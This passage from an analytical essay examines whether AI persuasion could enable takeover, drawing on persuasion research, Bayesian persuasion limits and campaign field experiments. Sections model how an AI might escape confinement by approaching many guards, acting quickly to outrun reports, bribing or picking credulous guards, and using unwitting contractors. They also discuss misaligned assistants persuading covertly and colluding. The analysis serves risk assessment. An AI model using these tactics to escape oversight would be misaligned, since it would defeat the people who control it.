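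Mercier also conceded that AI might gain most from tailoring its arguments to each person. The philosopher Peter Singer would presumably win over many more of his readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. Mercier couldn't see how anyone would do this on a large scale, because people have so little time. He added that an argument tailored to one person may be useless for convincing that person's friends, and much persuasion happens second-hand.

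As Barnes pointed out, AI could do the persuading, but people would still have to spend time listening, so the concession matters most for those who already spend hours with a chatbot.

Authority can also overcome people's skepticism. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a scientist at Yale told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. According to Wiblin's account of Mercier's book, about a quarter of the volunteers who were sure the shocks were real went to the highest voltage. Mercier stresses that the scientist had to argue with them, and that they had good reasons to trust Yale. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because a quarter is a large share if a plan needs only one helper, and people may one day have equally good reasons to trust an AI.

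Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* offers an anthropological criticism. The reviewer agrees that people aren't gullible but thinks Mercier is wrong to infer that deception is rare and usually fails. Mercier once gave 20 euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet because, he explains, it is awkward to call a respectable stranger a fraud. The reviewer thinks this awkwardness is why deception is common, since every society has conventions that people are reluctant to challenge and someone willing to exploit them.

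The reviewer also points to the many cultures with sorcerers and secret societies. Blacksmith clans among the Mande of West Africa encourage their neighbours to believe that the clans have occult powers, and generally believe it themselves. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argues that shamans compete to convince people that they can influence events nobody controls, which makes their performances more elaborate over time. The reviewer suspects that vigilance has made deceivers more skilled without reducing their number.

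Most of these deceivers work within narrow limits. The fake doctor got 20 euros, and a shaman offers help that sick people already want. But Mercier's own account of bad medicine suggests that people judge sources badly when they get no clear feedback. Most illnesses pass whatever the patient does, so a useless remedy often seems to work, whereas nobody believes holy water can fix a computer, because it never does. Officials who ask an AI whether a treaty will hold, or whether another AI is safe, may wait years to learn whether the answer was right.

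### Are humans already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They make the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and use simple software.

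In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines far surpass people in only a few real tasks, such as chess, where speed matters a lot. In many other tasks, they think most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random. They believe human performance in forecasting and persuasion is already close to that limit. If they are right, AI will be much easier to control.

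Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning suits forecasting better than persuasion, because a persuader who fails can ask what went wrong and try again, while a forecaster can't make an election less random. They partly anticipate this when they say it isn't clear how far their prediction should allow for humans' limited patience. An AI might outperform a trained human mainly because it never tires of the conversation, and it is hard to say whether that would count against their prediction.

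Their emphasis on self-interest is still valuable. They complain that in many tests of AI persuasion, subjects lose nothing by being persuaded, or at most give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often support anyway. But a prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest covers only part of what takeover scenarios need. A politician who drops a loyal aide because of false advice from an AI, for example, believes that doing so is in their own interest.

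In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that some errors are unavoidable but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It compares doing so to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. The Project argues that someone who had never left their native village couldn't have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. The most talented person in a city usually outdoes the most talented person in a village, and new methods then improve on both. It also sees no particular reason why evolution on the savanna would have produced the best possible persuaders.

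That is a fair reason to doubt that the limit lies exactly at the human level, but it doesn't show how much higher the limit could be. Persuasion requires a listener who is willing to change their mind, whereas a runner's speed depends mostly on the runner. Jobs and Reagan also had an easier task, since they mostly sold people things they were glad to have.

A 2026 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, goes further and says the prediction about persuasion is already proving false. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. It also cites suicides linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly encouraged by an AI companion. The debates didn't test whether people could be persuaded to act against their own interests. The other cases don't show whether a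 trained human would have had more or less influence, or how many similar conversations did no harm.

The essay's broader and stronger objection is that human persuaders' lack of progress is weak evidence that they have reached a true limit, because a limit of human ability is hard to distinguish from a true one until something exceeds it. For example, human experts' accuracy at predicting protein structures stalled at about 40%, but the AI system AlphaFold later reached about 90%, which showed that irreducible randomness had not caused the experts' plateau.

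Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against expert humans and wrote, in a passage Clark quotes, that training people "does not appear to close" AI's lead. But results on opinion ratings and small donations don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. If that prediction failed, their optimism about control would lose some support, but they could keep their general view. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they say the core of that view is an account of how technology and society affect each other rather than any specific forecast.

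### Assistants that filter persuasion

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expects AI assistants to protect people even if AI becomes very persuasive. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, Fridman asks him to imagine an AI that can convince you of anything. LeCun replies that a hostile government's AI will have to talk to your AI assistant instead of you. He expects the assistant to be at least as smart and to work "like a spam filter", so that you never see the message, just as you never see most junk email.

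Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break this argument into its premises. One is a forecast that everyone's assistant will match the attacker's AI. Another is the causal claim that the assistant will block the attack before it reaches its user. LeCun also relies on history, in which defenders have usually found countermeasures, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

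Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's views with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. The two agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. A filter that lets some attacks through is good enough if people can repair the damage, but may not be if one successful attack does permanent damage.

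The most direct objection is that the assistant itself might be the persuader. In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project make this point about ordinary cybersecurity, arguing that people can rely on Gmail's spam filter because it "definitely isn't plotting against you". An employer who has to worry about spies needs both good software and a way to know whose side the staff are on.

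Rival assistants might not help, since *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* warns that AIs with different goals could still collude. An assistant well placed to filter information for its user would also be able to censor it effectively.

LeCun recognizes part of this problem. In the same interview, he calls the concentration of power in a few companies' private AI systems a much bigger danger than everything else, and argues for openly available models so that people can choose among many assistants. His argument for a filter is therefore most convincing when there are many independent AIs and the attacker is an outsider, such as a fraudster or a foreign government. If most people use copies of a few models, and one of those models is misaligned, the model doing the filtering may also be the attacker.

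### A limit for rational listeners

Economists have worked out how much a speaker can influence someone who reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result in full. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

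If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions with a deliberately imperfect test. Suppose that out of 100 defendants, the test implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone it implicates is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions without lying, and half of those convicted are innocent.

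He can't get more than 60, for a reason that applies to any rational listener. Before hearing the evidence, she can't expect it to raise her belief on average, because if she did, she would already believe more. So her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to her starting belief.

Call her starting belief *p* and the level at which she acts *t*, and let *x* be the chance that the evidence brings her to *t* or above. In those cases her belief is at least *t*, and in all others it is at least zero. The average must therefore be at least *x* × *t*. But the average equals *p*, so

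*x* × *t* ≤ *p*, and therefore *x* ≤ *p*/*t*.

For the judge, this limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The prosecutor reaches it by leaving the judge only just convinced of guilt whenever she convicts and certain of innocence whenever she acquits.

The judge doesn't lose by listening, either. Without an investigation, she would acquit everybody and be right in 70 of 100 cases. With one, she is right about the 40 people she acquits and the 30 guilty people she convicts, so she is still right in 70 cases. This matches the first step of Mercier's argument, since a listener who understands the speaker's motives can't do worse on average by paying attention.

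Listeners can also benefit from persuasion. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies an AI that has the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and whose goal is to get a human to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the AI reveals information in the way that best serves this goal, the human can expect to get more answers right than without its help, but at most one and a half times as many.

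A rational guard might think there is a 1% chance that letting an AI out is justified, and need to be 90% sure before doing it. The chance of persuading this guard is at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. When the guard is 90% sure, they are right nine times out of ten, so the chance of persuading them wrongly is at most about 0.1%.

Lying isn't enough for an AI to beat the limit, even though the prosecutor had to be honest. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a speaker who can't commit in advance to one investigation still does no better than Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, as long as listeners correctly anticipate what the speaker will do. If listeners know that a company could run many studies and pick its favourite, they demand stronger evidence from any one of them.

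The speaker is more persuasive if the listener is wrong about where the evidence comes from. A politician who hears the same story from six sources will be too confident if all six depend on one AI, as in the trusted-adviser scenario. Listeners also make mistakes in reasoning, such as counting the same evidence twice. The limit describes the chances as the listener would calculate them, so it can be wrong in practice if their starting beliefs are wrong.

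An AI could also lower the confidence that the guard requires by changing what the guard stands to gain or lose, through a bribe or perhaps a friendship that makes refusing painful. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments and all other changes to the listener's incentives. If the guard needed only 10% confidence instead of 90%, the limit would rise from 1.1% to 10%. Choosing a different guard could help even more, because the limit is 33% for someone who starts out 30% convinced and requires 90% confidence.

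Real people often break these assumptions, so 1.1% isn't a forecast of what a guard would do. Researchers do use the model to study AI. For example, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses it to test language models as persuaders. For takeover scenarios, the calculation mainly shows how much the outcome depends on whether people can judge their sources. Mercier thinks they are good at this, but in the trusted-adviser scenario they may have no independent way to judge the source.

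### One convert and many witnesses

If an AI's plan requires persuading only one guard, it can approach many, and a small chance of success with each can add up to a large chance overall. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI approaches 100 guards, and each independently has a 1.1% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.989^100, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 67%.

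Independence is a strong assumption, however. It might hold if each guard faced a separate question, such as whether there was a fire in their own building. But if all 100 guard copies of the same AI and must judge whether it is safe to release, the same answer is right for all of them. Showing them all the same evidence leaves the chance that any guard is convinced at 1.1%. Giving each guard different evidence in private could raise it to about 12% at most. That is the 1% chance that the AI really is safe, plus 11% for mistakes, since each of the 100 guards has a 1.1% chance of being convinced and a convinced guard has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The guards could reduce the risk further by sharing what they were shown.

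Guards can also report what happened. Go back to the independent case, and suppose each approach has a 20% chance of leading to a report that ends the whole plan. The AI approaches the guards one at a time. In the other 79% of cases nothing happens and it moves on to the next person. What matters is whether the first agreement comes before the first report. If *c* is the chance of agreement and *q* the chance of a report, the AI's chance of success is

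*c*/(*c* + *q*) = 0.011/(0.011 + 0.2), or about 5%.

On average, the plan ends after about five approaches, so having 1,000 guards instead of 100 makes almost no difference. An AI ten times as persuasive would succeed about 36% of the time. Because the plan has to stay secret, cutting the risk of a report from 20% to 2% would help the original AI about as much.

This makes it much harder to recruit people who know what they are joining. It matters less if the AI hires a contractor for what looks like an ordinary job, because the contractor has nothing to report. Acting quickly also helps the AI: if it contacts all 100 guards at once and needs only one open door, its chance goes back up to 67%, even though about 20 guards will report it. And a report stops the plan only if somebody acts on it. In *AI 2027*, the committee fails to act after the leak.

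## Field experiments on campaigns and the media

Critics who say persuasion is hard are mostly thinking of elections, because social scientists have spent more than 80 years studying how far campaigns change votes. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, from May until the presidential election in November. The campaign converted only about 8% of them from one side to the other, while far more became more firmly attached to a candidate they already favoured. In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Joseph Klapper argued that the media in general also reinforce opinions much more often than they change them.

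Interviews alone couldn't show what the campaign had caused, since nobody knew how the same people would have voted without it. Critics also suggested that each party's advertising might be powerful but cancel out the other's. By the 2010s most reviews of the research had rejected the idea that campaigns have minimal effects. Field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, then revived the idea.

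### Forty-nine campaign experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing studies with nine new ones. Their best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and visits on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence.

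Working America, an organisation affiliated with a large federation of American trade unions, did the canvassing for the new studies. In most of them, it first recruited voters by mail for an online survey with dozens of political, social and cultural questions, which made it harder for voters to connect the survey with a later visit. The researchers then randomly assigned each household to a persuasive conversation or a placebo one. In the persuasive conversation, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Both conversations opened with the same words, so the researchers could limit the comparison to people who had answered the door. They then surveyed everyone the canvassers had reached again and estimated the effect from the difference between the two groups' support for the candidate.

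Kalla and Broockman averaged the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each interval in the table is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Type of contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General elections, last two months, earlier studies | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General elections, last two months, visits and calls only, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
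| General elections, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The top row means that a campaign wins over about one in 800 voters it contacts late in a general election, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Rival advertising can't be cancelling out a larger effect, because an opponent doesn't know which voters are in the treated group and so can't aim its replies at them.

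Kalla and Broockman found effects in general elections in two rare circumstances. One is when campaigns contact voters early and researchers survey them immediately afterward. In late August 2016, visits by Working America raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. That effect had disappeared by election day, and similar visits closer to the election had no effect even immediately afterward.

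The other exception is when a candidate takes an unusually unpopular position and opponents spend heavily to find voters who might care about it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom didn't know that the sitting senator disagreed with them. The letters moved their votes by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left leaflets attacking the governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards his opponent and white voters moved away, which the organisation hadn't foreseen. It then took many white voters off its list. Kalla and Broockman warn that such results could be flukes, since a few studies out of dozens will look successful by chance.

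*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman, reported that using experiments to choose which voters to target won Working America an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in a Senate race elsewhere. If these results are real, they suggest that an AI could outdo ordinary campaigns by running such tests constantly and cheaply. But each test shows the message to many people it doesn't suit, which is a much bigger problem for a secret plot than for a public campaign.

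### Advertisements and social media

Many researchers have suspected that small average effects hide large ones, which appear only when the right message reaches the right person at the right time. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, running 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of 49 real campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement for comparison. On average, a political advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (interval about 0.01 to 0.09) and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points (about −0.7 to 2.1). The change in voting intentions could be due to chance.

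The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and praise, and in closely fought and safe states. This makes it less likely that an AI could gain much just by matching its message to a voter's party or state. The results are weaker evidence about an AI that knows a particular person well, because Coppock and colleagues compared broad groups.

Campaigns also test their own advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed all 146 such experiments that the company Swayable ran on videos supporting Democratic candidates or attacking Republicans in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and about half a million people. The average video moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018 (interval 1.6 to 2.9), by 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency (0.9 to 1.5), and by 0.8 points in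 the presidential race (0.7 to 1.0).

Some videos worked better than others, but almost no feature, such as an angry tone or a new fact, reliably predicted a video's success from one election to the next, so campaigns had to test their videos to find the best ones. The estimates of Hewitt et al. imply that even a presidential advertisement better than about 98% of the others would have moved the vote by only about 1.5 points. An AI might produce something unlike any of these videos, but it would have to be very different to transform an election.

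These figures are probably too high for real campaigns, because people in the tests answered questions right after watching the videos. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, point out that such tests isolate one message from everything else voters hear during an election and may take place before party loyalties are fully activated.

Experiments on real social media feeds support this. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), researchers studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of them for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. However, campaigns aimed most of the presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to ask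 for money, so the experiment wasn't a strong test of whether advertising can convert opponents.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, went further and had people leave the platforms for the last six weeks before the election. In a sample of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, they found that leaving reduced political participation, mostly online, but had little or no effect on political views or on belief in claims of election fraud. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

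Experiments that take individual people off Facebook don't change those people's friends, newspapers or politicians. If a platform changes a whole society at once, people who leave it still live in the changed society, so these experiments will miss most of the effect. The same problem would affect attempts to test Altman's accidental takeover scenario, in which everyone talks to the same AI.

Testing a whole campaign instead of a single message partly addresses this problem. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million programme that showed anti-Trump and pro-Biden advertisements to persuadable voters in five closely contested states for eight months. They found no evidence that it changed average turnout. Turnout doesn't show which candidate people chose, but Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured local vote shares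 after a smaller set of online advertisements, seen 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect.

### When people do move

The effects are larger where ballots carry no party labels. In the table, the average for ballot measures is clearly above zero, and the average for primaries is higher still but very uncertain. In the 2015 Philadelphia mayoral primary, Working America's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later.

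Conversations can also change attitudes that seem deeply held. In a 2016 experiment in South Florida, Broockman and Kalla studied deep canvassing. Canvassers spent about ten minutes with each voter and asked about times when others had judged them for being different, rather than reciting arguments. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters heard arguments against it. Kalla and Broockman cite this result as an exception to the usual pattern.

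Broockman and Kalla later paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN instead. According to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), they watched CNN for almost six hours a week for four weeks during the 2020 campaign. Their opinion of Trump fell by about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which would move someone in the exact middle of a group past about 3% of its members. Their views on issues in the news moved by about 0.05 standard deviations, a shift that could be due to chance. The 2025 paper found slightly larger effects in its own field experiment with online creators during the 2024 elections, and calls them large by the standards of American political communication.

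*The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, found signs of a bigger influence. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added Fox News in some American towns and not in others. After adjusting for differences between the towns, the economists found that which ones got the channel had little to do with local politics. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got it. Few people there watched it, so the economists estimated that it had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on who counts as a viewer. These viewers had chosen the channel and could watch it for years, which makes them more like people who consult an AI than voters who are sent a leaflet are.

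### Chatbots in the field

Campaigns began using persuasive chatbots in earnest for the 2026 American midterm elections. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate candidates and exchange text messages with thousands of voters at once. Some people in the industry expect the bots to revolutionise campaigning, while others think political texts are annoying whether a person or a bot writes them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use the bots mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

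Estimates of what such bots can achieve still depend partly on guesswork. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports one calculation that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though traditional methods can currently reach more people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of human persuasion's 16-point effect in a survey experiment would remain in a real campaign.

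The closest test of a chatbot with a hidden agenda is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers paid 3,160 registered voters to use an assistant they had built to resemble ChatGPT. After at least four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly selected some participants' assistants to start arguing against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These assistants raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

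Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.00 to 0.07). One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it fits conversations about jobs and money, but after five weeks the assistant had mentioned it to only a third of its targets. They then added economic news and suggested questions to every participant's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and usually briefly. People whose ordinary chats gave it many chances to raise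 the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats gave it few, but their opinions didn't change any more.

Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so they seem to have noticed something. A company or an AI that pushed harder might persuade more people but would be easier to catch.

This counts against scenarios in which an assistant gradually converts the public through asides in conversations about other topics. But Velez and colleagues list reasons a determined persuader might do better. They told the assistant to be restrained, didn't train it to be more persuasive, and gave users only about a month to get to know it. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content.

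A smaller test within the same experiment is more worrying. Before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant evidently has much more influence when people are discussing the subject it slants. People also learn from asking a chatbot questions. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with official information on the state's 2024 ballot measures. These voters answered detailed questions better than those who used an ordinary digital guide.

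### Why effects are small, and for whom

Party loyalty is the most familiar explanation for small campaign effects. Working America's canvassers in North Carolina left leaflets about the governor's race and a state Supreme Court race without party labels. The leaflets raised support for the court candidate by about 9 points (interval roughly 1 to 17), but for the candidate for governor by less than 4, which could be due to chance. Some people may have filled in the survey with the leaflet in front of them, so the 9-point estimate is probably too high.

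But loyalty may matter less than how much people already know. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, showed 291 messages to a total of 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Messages were more persuasive when they contained more information and when they were about a candidate people knew less about. Some people even abandoned their party's candidate. These results suggest that people were learning from the messages more than they were resisting them out of party loyalty.

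If an AI asks a contractor to assemble equipment for an unknown company, he is in a similar position to a voter in the court race. He knows almost nothing about the client, and no party tells him what to think of it, so a convincing website and a few polite emails may be enough to persuade him. The small effects of campaigns therefore give little reason to think he would be hard to persuade. They give more reason to think so of a guard who has heard many times why the AI must stay confined and, like a voter in November, has already made up his mind.

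An AI adviser can use an official's strong loyalties instead of trying to change them. In the trusted-adviser scenario, the AI tells a politician that an aide is undermining the cause the politician already supports. Campaigns also find it easier to get supporters to act than to convert opponents. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's visits raised turnout by nearly two percentage points, but its attempts to change presidential votes there had no detectable effect.

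Rival messages can weaken persuasion without directly countering it. According to Kalla and Broockman, by election day voters have heard from the news nearly everything they care to remember, so a canvasser has little to add. Canvassing can have more effect early in a campaign, but the effect fades as voters receive other information. An official who hears about a subject only from one AI would be like an early-campaign voter who never receives that other information. Keeping the official in that position would be difficult, because the AI would have to screen out routine news and casual conversation as well as its critics. The Ohio effect disappeared over the course of an ordinary election, without anyone having to find the voters and correct what they had heard.

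Brief contact explains the small effects in these experiments less well than it first seems to. Ten minutes of deep canvassing had effects that lasted for months, while more than 20 hours of CNN changed Fox News viewers' opinions only slightly. This weakens the argument that AI will persuade people mainly because it has unlimited time for them. Still, the researchers paid those viewers to watch a channel they hadn't chosen, so the result may not apply to an official who chooses to consult an AI.

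Inattention doesn't fully explain the small effects either. Coppock and colleagues showed people political advertisements, and more than 90% remembered seeing one, but the effects were still tiny. Canvassers at the door had people's attention too. Outside experiments, a persuader first has to get people to listen, which was hard for the assistant with views on basic income. But an official already listens to their AI adviser.

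The evidence from campaigns is therefore most useful against scenarios that require persuading a large public, such as Kastner's story of a company head who rises to power with the help of personalised nudges. Even there, a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. The evidence is much less relevant to scenarios that require only a few people. If campaigns win over one voter in 800, that is 125,000 people in an electorate of 100 million, far more than any plot needs. Far fewer people would be persuaded by a message to commit a serious crime than to change their vote, which is secret and carries no penalty, but measuring an average effect wouldn't identify those few.

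## Laboratory experiments on resistance and belief polarization

Some people go beyond the claim that persuasion rarely works and think that arguing with people makes them hold their views more firmly. If so, an AI that argued with a guard would leave the guard more determined to refuse. The idea draws heavily on laboratory research on belief polarization, in which people with opposed views move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

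### The death penalty experiment

The classic study is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

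The students first saw a card giving a study's result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their views. They then read about the study's methods and what critics had said, judged how convincing the study was, wrote a short essay explaining their judgement, and rated the change in their views again. They repeated this for the other study.

After seeing only cards with the studies' results, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving towards the result on each card. Their views moved apart after they read the details and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked. Supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated the other 2.2 points more convincing. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents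 said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

The 1.5 and 1.7 points are the students' own estimates of how far they had moved. To estimate this, people have to remember their earlier view and judge how the reading changed it. Someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may well feel surer, yet give the same answer as before when asked about the death penalty itself. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in the changes people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), replications that measured attitudes before and after the reading found none. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) called genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

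The experiment also lacked a control group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock repeated it online with 118 people and found much the same pattern. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour, and opponents 3.1 points against. But Guess and Coppock had also randomly assigned other participants to read two studies on the same side, or studies with no clear result. People who read two studies in favour of deterrence believed in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two against it. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

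### Motivated scepticism

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, also distrusted self-reported change, and suspected that many earlier experiments had used arguments too dull to provoke a reaction. They took their own arguments from real political parties and campaign groups. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, they told the students to be even-handed and asked them six questions about gun control or affirmative action before and after each task.

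In one task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, which were labelled with sources such as the National Rifle Association. The third of students who knew most about politics chose like-minded sources 70–75% of the time. In another task, students rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. They also spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and most of the thoughts students listed about those arguments were objections.

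The most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme on affirmative action after rating the arguments, while the least knowledgeable third mostly didn't polarize. This is better evidence than students' own reports of how far they had moved, but each group had only about 40 people, and some of the results met only a loose statistical standard. There was again no control group, so the students' views might have hardened simply because they had spent time thinking about the subject, which is the explanation Kuhn and Lao favoured for the earlier findings.

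The evidence for bias is stronger than that for polarization, and it doesn't always support the critics of takeover scenarios. A well-informed guard will probably think of objections to an AI's arguments for releasing it. But the same bias would lead a politician to accept an AI's report too easily if it confirmed their views, and knowing a lot about politics might make this worse. Taber and Lodge add that scepticism can be reasonable, since new political information often comes from opponents with something to gain.

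### The backfire effect

In 2005 and 2006 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested whether corrections in the news work by giving students realistic articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and adding a correction to some of them at random. One correction concerned Iraq, where American forces had found no weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read it became more convinced that the weapons had been found. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens someone's belief in the false claim.

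They found a backfire effect in two of their five experiments. Journalists and researchers often treated it as a general law of human nature, as Nyhan (2021) later complained in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tried to replicate the backfire effect on a much larger scale, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and failed. Guess and Coppock, however, count one case of backfire in 36 versions of the original design. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other party. But people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts.

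Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter for an experiment on correcting a false claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in opinions as well as in factual beliefs. Besides the death penalty experiment, they showed 1,170 people videos about the minimum wage. Shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they also presented invented evidence about gun control to a representative sample of 2,122 Americans. They estimated the effects separately for people who started on each side of an issue. Of 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, though fewer than half were clearly different from zero.

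In the minimum wage experiment, people who watched two videos in favour of an increase wanted a higher minimum than people who watched one video from each side. The difference was about $0.60 an hour among those initially opposed and $1.40 among those initially in favour. The gun control evidence changed opinions less, but when it went against stricter laws, support fell by about 7 points among people who had favoured them.

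These experiments measure average effects, so they can't rule out backlash, where a few people's views move in the opposite direction from the evidence. Guess and Coppock also suspect that evidence might still polarize people in political settings where the two sides routinely insult each other.

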